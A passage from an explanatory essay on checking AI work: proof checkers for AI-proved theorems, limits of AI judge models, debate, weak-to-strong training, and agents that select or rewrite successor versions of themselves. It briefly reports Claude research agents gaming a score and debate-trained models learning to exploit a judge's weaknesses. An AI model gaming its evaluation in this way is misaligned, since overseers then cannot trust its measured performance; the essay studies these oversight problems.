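In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. A computer would have accepted the theorem anyway, since it was true. The experts wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed, and they finished checking it by November 25. The existence of pure quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions is therefore proved, but people who understood the physics had to establish that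 this was what the model had proved.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Elliptic-curve seeds | Yang–Mills theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judges had to understand | A formal statement that experts had already vetted | How the standard turns random bytes into seeds | What makes a quantum theory count as Yang–Mills theory |
| What they could leave to a computer | Every step of the proof | Generating the seeds and comparing them | Every step of the proof |
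| Time from announcement or claim to acceptance | 1 day | Less than 2 days | About a month |

The month-long delay was partly due to the committee's policy of holding back the material while it worked. Lausson (2026), in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, reports that mathematicians grew frustrated before part of it appeared on November 10. If the committee had published at once, more people could have looked for problems, but some readers would have mistaken the weaker theorem for the one OpenAI had announced. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, but it decided that the physics community should set the policy. It released everything else it had, with each item labeled as unassessed.

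### Correct is not the same as important

A proof checker can verify a pointless theorem as readily as a famous one. Alpöge didn't have to persuade anyone that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, because mathematicians had wanted a proof for 167 years. The other two results show that a difficult result can be much less important than its difficulty suggests. Anthropic says that most researchers already trusted the NIST curves. Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that the Yang–Mills proof, 1,147 pages in its informal version, confirmed something physicists had taken for granted.

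Credit needs yet another kind of checking. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI's proof did not properly credit the earlier work its construction rests on. Lean can't detect this, because borrowed and original ideas produce equally valid steps. A spectacular proof is strong evidence that somebody is very able, but without an honest account of its sources, a novice trying to identify experts may trust whoever announced it too much and overlook the people whose ideas made it possible.

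Checking a proof also doesn't show anyone why the theorem is true. Two days after Alpöge's release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements and doesn't fully prove any of them, although the Lean code does. So mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true before they had a complete account that a person could follow.

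In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists objected to this kind of progress in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

They are right that a problem is a worse proxy for understanding if someone can solve it without being able to explain the solution. But some people only need to know that a theorem is true. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of these became unconditional as soon as the proof was confirmed. Understanding may also follow sooner than the first version suggested. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less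 than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI but warns that a badly run rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. Judging from the finite simple groups, one way this could happen is that mathematicians build on thousands of definitions that nobody has read. A wrong definition could then go unnoticed for a long time while more and more valid proofs come to depend on it.

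### What most sciences lack

All three results answered a question that people had already agreed on, and checking each answer took far less work than discovering it. A good prize needs the same two features. Most breakthroughs in other sciences lack at least one of them.

Everyone understands the question of whether a new drug prolongs life, but answering it may take years and thousands of patients. Karikó and Weissman's work on mRNA had no agreed question to answer and no quick test, so the editors who rejected their paper had to rely on their own opinion of what mattered.

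A different problem arises when results are easy to check but people haven't agreed on which questions matter. OpenAI's 722 papers answered many more questions than any mathematician could have been following. Even when Lean has confirmed a result, readers still have to decide whether it is worth an afternoon of their time, which takes the same judgement a journal editor needs.

*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have solved nearly 90 per cent of them. When the organisers showed it the human solutions to the rest, it pointed out subtle errors in them, and the final count was 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, a physicist who had written one of the faulty answers, had missed his error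 but could recognise it once the model pointed it out. He now has the model look for mistakes in his old papers.

That worked because the problems were well-defined calculations. The deepest questions in physics are much more open, and their answers must eventually agree with experiments. Huxiu reports that a researcher claims to have worked out a new approach to quantum gravity with GPT-6 Astra. No experiment or proof checker can currently test it, so other physicists will have to judge it by its arguments.

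## Can an AI model judge a model better than itself?

Experts can grade a medical explanation or an essay, which a proof checker cannot. But experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI model, called a *judge model*. It receives a prompt with one or two answers and returns a verdict, such as which answer is better or whether an answer is safe. On a multiple-choice test, the judge can answer the questions itself, and the evaluated model gets a point each time its answer matches the judge's.

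A new model may be better than every model available to judge it. The judge is then much like Kruger and Dunning's weakest students, who had to grade grammar tests that were mostly better than their own. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how misleading such grades can be and asked how much it helps to add some *ground truth*, meaning correct scores from a more reliable source such as an expert.

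### A perfect model in last place

Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions. The judge is right on questions 1 to 6, model A on questions 1 to 8, and model B on all ten. The judge marks both models by comparing their answers with its own.

| | Right on questions | True score | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 1 to 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Model A | 1 to 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Model B | 1 to 10 | 10 | 6 |

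Model A gives the same answers as the judge on the first six questions, which both get right, and on the last two, which both get wrong. Their wrong answers match because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Model B answers every question correctly, so it loses a point for each of the judge's four mistakes and comes last.

Dorner and colleagues proved that the ranking always reverses when there are two possible answers and every evaluated model is right wherever the judge is right. A model's score is then the judge's accuracy plus the model's error rate, so A scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and B scores 0.6 + 0 = 0.6. Human judges can mislead in the same way, for example by underrating an original researcher who disagrees with them because she avoids their shared mistakes.

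The judge's mistakes do much less harm if they are unrelated to the models' mistakes. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time would then match A on 56 per cent of questions and B on 60 per cent, and so rank them correctly. Dorner and colleagues simulated such a judge on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was right 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly.

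Real judges make less convenient mistakes. Earlier research found that a better classifier usually gets right nearly everything a worse one does. Llama 3 70B answered 79 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, but its judgments put the ten best models of July 2024 badly out of order, though not fully in reverse.

### Why high agreement isn't enough

Developers often justify using a judge model by reporting how often it agrees with experts. But a judge that grades 90 per cent of each model's answers correctly can make all its mistakes on a given model in the same direction. If it wrongly passes 10 per cent of one model's answers, a true score of 80 per cent becomes 90. If it wrongly fails 10 per cent of a better model's answers, a true score of 85 per cent becomes 75, which is 15 points below the weaker model's score.

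A judge that agrees with the correct verdict on a fraction *a* of a model's answers can shift that model's score by up to 1 − *a* in either direction. Its ranking of two models is therefore guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *a*). The best models often differ by a few percentage points or less. To guarantee the right order for two models 2 points apart, a judge would need more than 99 per cent agreement on each of them.

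This is the worst case. A judge that overrates every model by the same amount would rank them correctly. But without some ground truth about a new model, a developer can't tell whether the judge overrates it by the same amount as the others.

### Correcting a judge with a few true scores

Suppose a judge model marks 80 per cent of another model's 10,000 answers as correct. Experts then grade 200 more of that model's answers and find 73 per cent correct, while the judge marks 82 per cent of those 200 as correct. The judge appears to overestimate accuracy by 9 percentage points, so subtracting 9 from the original 80 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 71 per cent.

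The name for this method is *prediction-powered inference*. In symbols, the estimate is

(1/*N*) × Σ *j*ᵢ + (1/*n*) × Σ (*s*ₖ − *j*ₖ),

where *j* is the judge's score for an answer and *s* is the true score, both either 0 or 1. The first sum runs over the *N* answers that only the judge has scored, and the second over the *n* answers with both scores. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is unbiased for any *n* and *N*, so it is neither too high nor too low on average.

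An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the judge's verdicts have little to do with the truth, the correction is so noisy that the developer would do better to ignore the judge and average the 200 expert grades. A refined version therefore gives the judge more or less weight depending on *r*, the correlation between its scores and the true ones. With the best weight and unlimited judge scores, the developer gets the same precision as from

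1 / (1 − *r*²)

times as many expert grades. Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same data.

| Correlation *r* | Each expert grade is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 grades |
| 0.5 | 1.3 grades |
| 0.7 | 2.0 grades |
| 0.9 | 5.3 grades |

High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time and the judge passes 95 per cent of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the truth on 90.5 per cent of answers and isn't biased, but its correlation with the truth is zero, so it doesn't reduce the number of expert grades needed.

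### At best, half the labels

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem is that *r*² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Even unlimited judge scores then can't reduce the number of expert grades needed by more than half.

1. Let *b* be the share of the model's answers that are right. Replace each of the judge's verdicts with the probability that the answer is right given that verdict. If 90 per cent of the answers it passes are right, a pass becomes 0.9. This step can't lower *r*².
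2. An answer with probability *c* is right with probability *c*, so the average squared error of the judge's new score is *c*(1 − *c*).
3. Someone who called such answers right with probability *c* would be mistaken with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*), exactly twice the squared error. If *e* is the average of these error rates, the average squared error is *e*/2.
4. The squared correlation is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the true scores, *b*(1 − *b*). So *r*² is at most 1 − *e*/(2*b*(1 − *b*)).
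5. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, *e* is at least the model's error rate, 1 − *b*. Substituting this gives *r*² ≤ 1 − 1/(2*b*), and so 1/(1 − *r*²) ≤ 2*b* ≤ 2.

The last step gives a tighter limit for models that are far from perfect. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, the number of expert grades needed falls by a factor of at most 1.6, so a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 grades still needs at least 625.

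The theorem assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that experts grade a random sample of them, and that the developer wants an unbiased estimate. It also assumes that the judge grades correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. On yes-or-no questions, this last condition means the judge is no better at the test than the model.

The condition can fail when judging an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. The theorem doesn't rule out a cheap judge for tasks with easily checked answers, but it is discouraging for tasks where a judge has to solve the problem to recognise a correct answer.

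### Tests on real models

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, each expert grade was worth less than two, and often much less, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. They also used MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbots' replies to the same prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the value of each expert grade came close to two for some models but never reached it.

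Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability for each MMLU answer instead of a single choice, the factor rose, but it stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, so the figures don't show how well current judges do, though the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

One way around the limit is to accept a slightly biased estimate in exchange for a more precise one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the expert grades to work out a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, and rules out estimates that would require rates outside that range. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with similar methods. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to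 about 30 per cent. The gains were largest when there were few expert grades, but they are far too small to make expert grades unnecessary.

### Bias that more comparisons can't reveal

Judge models often favour long or elaborate answers, and developers try to correct for this statistically. They commonly give each answer a quality score and assume that the judge's choice between two answers depends on the difference in scores plus a bonus for length. They then estimate the bonus from the judge's choices and remove it.

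*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge's choices alone can't reveal the bonus. Suppose a judge treats long answers as if they were 2 points better than short ones. The long answers may really be 2 points better, or both kinds may be equally good and the judge may add 2 points for length. Both explanations predict the same choices, much as the agreement between Ann, Ben and Cleo fitted two opposite sets of accuracies. All 48 sets of real comparisons fitted every possible bonus equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

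A "debiased" score depends on an assumption, usually that an answer's length is unrelated to its quality. The correction makes the score more accurate if this is roughly true, but less accurate if longer answers really are better. A judge's preference for whichever answer comes first is easier to measure, because a developer can show it the same two answers in both orders.

Xu and colleagues describe two ways to get the missing information. A developer can obtain trusted labels for ten or more answers and check whether the correction brings the judge closer to those labels. Or the developer can write the same content in a short and a long version, so that any difference in how the judge treats them must come from length.

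They also tested 15 judges on sets of 30 answers of known quality. Five cheap judges favoured elaborate answers, and correcting for this bias helped them find many more of the five best answers. Llama 3.1 8B's share, for example, rose from 50 to 82 per cent. The most capable judges showed little of this bias, so correcting them made no difference.

### Consistent but wrong

A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent but useless. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judge models and about 541,000 judgements, found a milder version of this problem. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts when asked again (reliability above 0.95) but strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen chose the answer in its preferred position about 69 per cent of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose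 it half the time.

Raw agreement with experts also made the judges look better than they were. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 85 per cent of comparisons, but scored only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two figures differed by about 34 to 41 points across all 21 judges. Part of this gap is probably not due to chance agreement, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties.

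A judge's results on one test were a poor guide to its results on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers. Two of the best recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each right about 96 per cent of the time on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues found almost no bias towards longer answers in any judge, including GPT-4o-mini, but Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content. The studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues looked for a link between length and verdicts across ordinary answers, while Xu and colleagues kept the content fixed and added authoritative-sounding clauses. Xu and colleagues also found that the model marked answers down for obvious padding, so length alone probably doesn't explain its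 preference.

### Do more judges help?

Adding judges would be a good remedy if they made independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

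*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. In the main test *ρ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. The formula also implies that no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72 per cent of the questions, compared with about 94 per cent for nine independent judges of the same quality. The best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent, and on two other sets of questions it clearly beat the panel.

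Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using Dawid and Skene's method, but neither recovered more than 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because people disagree on many of the questions.

That objection doesn't explain similar results on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two replies was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. The table shows the results for 400 pairs of replies.

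| Panel | Average judge right | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strong judges come from different companies but share many of their mistakes. If two judges each err on 8 per cent of pairs, they would both err on about 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent. These judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict, or on roughly 5 per cent of pairs. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones made the panel's errors more independent and raised its accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, though the three strong judges alone were still more accurate. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety,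 the mixed panel was more accurate than those three, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0.

Ignoring the errors that judges share can make a tiny difference between two systems look conclusive. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and compared a test that counted ten judges' votes on each pair as separate observations with one that counted each pair once. In up to 28 per cent of samples, only the first test found a significant difference.

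Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, estimated that 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge. Giving the same model different instructions added little, because errors were more strongly correlated within model families (0.53) than across them (0.34). But when a candidate is better than all the judges, the panel will still mark its correct answers wrong wherever the judges share a mistake.

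### Do models favour their own answers?

Judge models often prefer their own answers. This could be bias, or a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations using mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks with known correct answers.

Among 11 models, those that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When the strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right to. For mathematics problems where only one of two solutions was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right about 97 per cent of the time when it preferred its own.

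But when the judge was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent of the time on general knowledge. Such cases are rare when a strong judge faces weaker models, but become more common as the other model improves. Judges made this mistake less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict.

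A model may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, rather than because it favours itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, favouring itself couldn't explain its original choice.

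Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference remained after this comparison. Some judges kept a clear bias. On general knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 72B was 19 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's, though this is based on only 50 questions. Roytburg and colleagues also found that having judges reason before judging reduced the remaining bias less reliably than Chen and colleagues had reported.

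A better model can lose the point because the judge favours its own answers or because the judge doesn't know the correct answer. A developer could reduce real favouritism by using a judge from another company, but that won't help if the new judge doesn't know the answer either.

### Letting stronger models argue

A judge that can't check an answer might learn more by hearing two strong models argue about it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable models defend opposing answers before a weaker judge. The model with the true answer is supposed to expose the flaws in the other's case, but the judge may reward the better debater instead, which is also a risk with Goldman's dialectical superiority.

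Experiments in 2023 and 2024 compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human and AI judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But in some of these experiments the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, so debate may have helped mainly by showing the judge quotations from it. In a 2024 study without hidden texts, judges were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone.

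*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. The judge could see the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it disagreed with. One model proposed a solution to a programming task or visual puzzle, a second copy of that model assessed whether the solution was right, and the judge, a weaker model, gave the verdict.

Debate helped in three of five pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In one of these pairings, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5 per cent. Debate helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong solutions that judges accepted. A single critique produced almost all of this reduction, and further rounds of argument added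 nothing measurable.

In the other two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic can help only if it finds errors the judge would miss and the judge can verify them.

Human judges may benefit from debate more consistently than AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments.

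| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken view of the topic, which is why the first figure is so low. Debate clearly helped them, but 57.6 per cent is still a poor basis for an important decision, since a coin toss would have been right half the time. When groups of people cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was small enough to be due to chance, but in most settings the AI judges gained less than the people did.

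Very weak judges may do better if the strong models cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and tried to reach a shared answer. With the weakest judge, this method beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. The method does not protect against a mistake that both models make, since they would have no disagreement to resolve.

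Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training with a weaker judge improved models' mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another study from that year found that debate training reduced this exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's scores.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

Debate is meant to improve the judge's verdicts. Researchers have also asked whether a strong model can learn to do a task well from verdicts that are often wrong. In *weak-to-strong training*, a strong model learns from examples labeled by a weaker one. Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023 with a GPT-2-level teacher and a GPT-4-level student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the student became much better than its teacher, although it was trained to reproduce the teacher's labels.

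The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model scores 60 per cent, and the student scores 81 per cent after learning from the weak model's labels and 90 per cent after learning from correct ones. With the weak model's labels, the student has recovered 21 points of the 30-point gap, or 0.7 of it.

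*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a strong student model can beat its weak teacher because the teacher's labels draw out abilities the student already has from earlier training on large amounts of text. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) tested hundreds of partly trained language models and found that the effect appears only after enough of this earlier training. Its mathematical analysis predicts that the student improves at first and then stops at a limit set by the teacher's bias. This fits the other evidence on judges, since a student can ignore random mistakes more easily than ones with a pattern.

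More weak labels can therefore do harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* proves that in some conditions the student beats its teacher only if the number of labels is within a certain range, and notes that large experiments with language models have found a similar decline as labels are added. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students taught by weak models have generally performed worse than those taught with correct labels. Its method tries to close this gap by learning which weak labels to trust.

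In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving known methods for having a small model teach one about eight times its size, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement vanished when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. Anthropic also found that the agents had sometimes gamed the score in ways the researchers had not foreseen.

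The agents made such fast progress because they had a reliable score to improve, and calculating that score takes correct labels. A developer whose new model is better than every available judge may have very few correct labels for the hardest tasks. The model might have learned far more than its teacher knew, but the developer would struggle to measure how much.

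## Can an AI system choose a better successor?

A *successor* is a new or modified AI system that may replace the one judging it. The judge can grade the successor's answers, but if the successor is at least as good as the judge, this reduces the number of expert grades needed by at most half. The judge can also read the successor's design and predict whether it will work, as a funding panel does with a proposal. Or someone can run the successor on tasks with known answers and measure its performance.

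Good predictions would be very useful because a model can suggest dozens of changes to a training method in an hour, but testing just one may take days on expensive chips.

### Predicting a result before the experiment

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could pick which of two competing research ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). The leading models they tried did no better than chance. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers, it picked the better idea in 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs.

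On 45 harder pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4 per cent of the time, and the majority view of five specialists was right 48.9 per cent of the time. The gap is only seven pairs, and the specialists spent about nine minutes on each pair, so this is weak evidence that the system beats experts. It does suggest that experts find the task very hard.

By October 2026, models could predict the results of experiments better than chance without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs, ran the changed programs, and asked five models to predict the new scores. In the table, *R*² is 1 if the predictions follow the results perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column estimates the gain from running only the idea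 the model rated highest, as a share of the gain from the best idea. This estimate assumes that predictions and results follow normal distributions, which makes the share equal to the square root of *R*².

| Model | *R*² | Right about the direction | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
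| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The figures for direction probably overstate the models' ability. The researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and telling a harmful idea from a helpful one should be easier than choosing among ideas that are all meant to help.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes, though a forecaster who is unsure should stay close to the average. When a change was twice the typical size, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 times the typical size on average. With an *R*² of 0.49, an ideal forecaster would have predicted about 1.0 times the typical size, so Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme. The models didn't favour their own ideas, which is encouraging if a system has to choose between its own design and someone else's.

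Records of similar experiments seem to help an AI system rank new changes more than general ability does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of real experiments on training and running AI models for *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. When Claude Opus 5 could read earlier records from the same project, the average correlation between its ranking of new changes and their true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other projects raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. In a comparison of 13 models on one project, the weakest model with records did slightly better than the strongest without them.

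Most of these experiments used very small models, so they don't show how well records would predict what happens in the largest training runs. Developers also have far fewer records of such runs.

### Choosing one experiment after another

A researcher must also decide what to try next after seeing a result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. The model being tested described each experiment, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always carried it out and reported the result. This way, the tested models' programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

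Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt. A model that reaches a given score in half the computing time the expert needed has a *compute multiplier* of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one task, but comparing everyone on the other seven gave almost the same figure. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. This is good evidence that a model can now choose experiments more efficiently than a strong human researcher when someone else sets the problem and every attempt gets a clear score.

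The multiplier doesn't measure how much better the model's final result was. Since December 2025 the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models' speed at reaching a good result is improving much faster than their ability to exceed it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. A system that rarely repeats experiments could replace itself with a successor that scored better only by chance.

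Claude Opus 5.0 also did much better with a clear score. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts whose results set the standard could see their scores. But a developer choosing between two advanced systems often has no agreed score for what matters most.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no truly new component in any of them. They found none in the experts' submissions either, so the result gives little evidence about whether people are more original than models. It does show that the benchmark rewards skilful use of known methods, which leaves open whether a model could recognise a better new method.

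TasteVal also doesn't test which problems a model would choose to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the research that people in the same areas went on to do, and the proposals fell well short of human research taste. The models could find the directions a community was working on, but had more trouble turning them into the concrete approaches that people pursued. But this comparison measures taste by agreement with the field, so an original researcher who was right when most colleagues were wrong would also score poorly.

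### AI reviewers

Reviewing a finished paper is easier than predicting a result, because the paper reports the result. AI reviewers do this about as well as human ones, by a fairly undemanding standard. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that its automated reviewer matched conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Human reviewers agreed with each other about as well at NeurIPS in 2021, when a second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

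Human scores still contain information that AI scores lack. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined 8,015 papers submitted to a large machine learning conference. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82 per cent of the time, the AI scores 71 per cent, and all the scores together 88 per cent. However, the acceptance decisions depend partly on the human reviews, so they aren't an independent standard for judging the scores.

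*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from a 2026 conference that gave authors both human and AI reviews. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Readers can be wrong about which advice helps them, so checking each criticism is more informative. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

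All of these studies compare AI reviewers with human opinions or decisions, so they don't show whether AI reviewers can pick out the papers that will matter in ten years, a task human reviewers do poorly.

### Agents that choose between versions of themselves

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that controls how the model plans, uses tools and checks its work. Some agents can edit this program, and each edited version is a possible successor. The language model stays the same, so this is a modest form of self-improvement.

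In theory, a *Gödel machine* would rewrite its own code only when it could prove the change would help. Such proofs are impractical, so current systems run each new version on a benchmark. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps old versions in an archive and repeatedly picks one to modify its own code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a version is more likely to be picked if it has a high score and few descendants.

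This assumes that the best coder is also the best at producing better coders. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, instead judge each version partly by its descendants. Their system works as follows:

1. It decides whether to create a new version or to give an existing version one more coding task. It creates new versions only as fast as test results accumulate.
2. To choose which version should modify itself, it adds up the tasks that each version and all its descendants have passed and failed.
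3. It draws a random number for each of these families. The draws centre on the family's pass rate and vary more if the family has few results, so a little-tested family still has a chance. The family with the highest draw wins.
4. When the budget runs out, it returns the version whose own results are best.

An invented example shows the difference this makes.

| | Own tasks passed | Descendants' tasks passed | Family pass rate |
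|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 12 of 20 | 20 of 60 | 40% |
| Version B | 8 of 20 | 36 of 60 | 55% |

A system that compared only the versions' own scores would choose A, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B, much as a university might value a mediocre researcher whose students do outstanding work.

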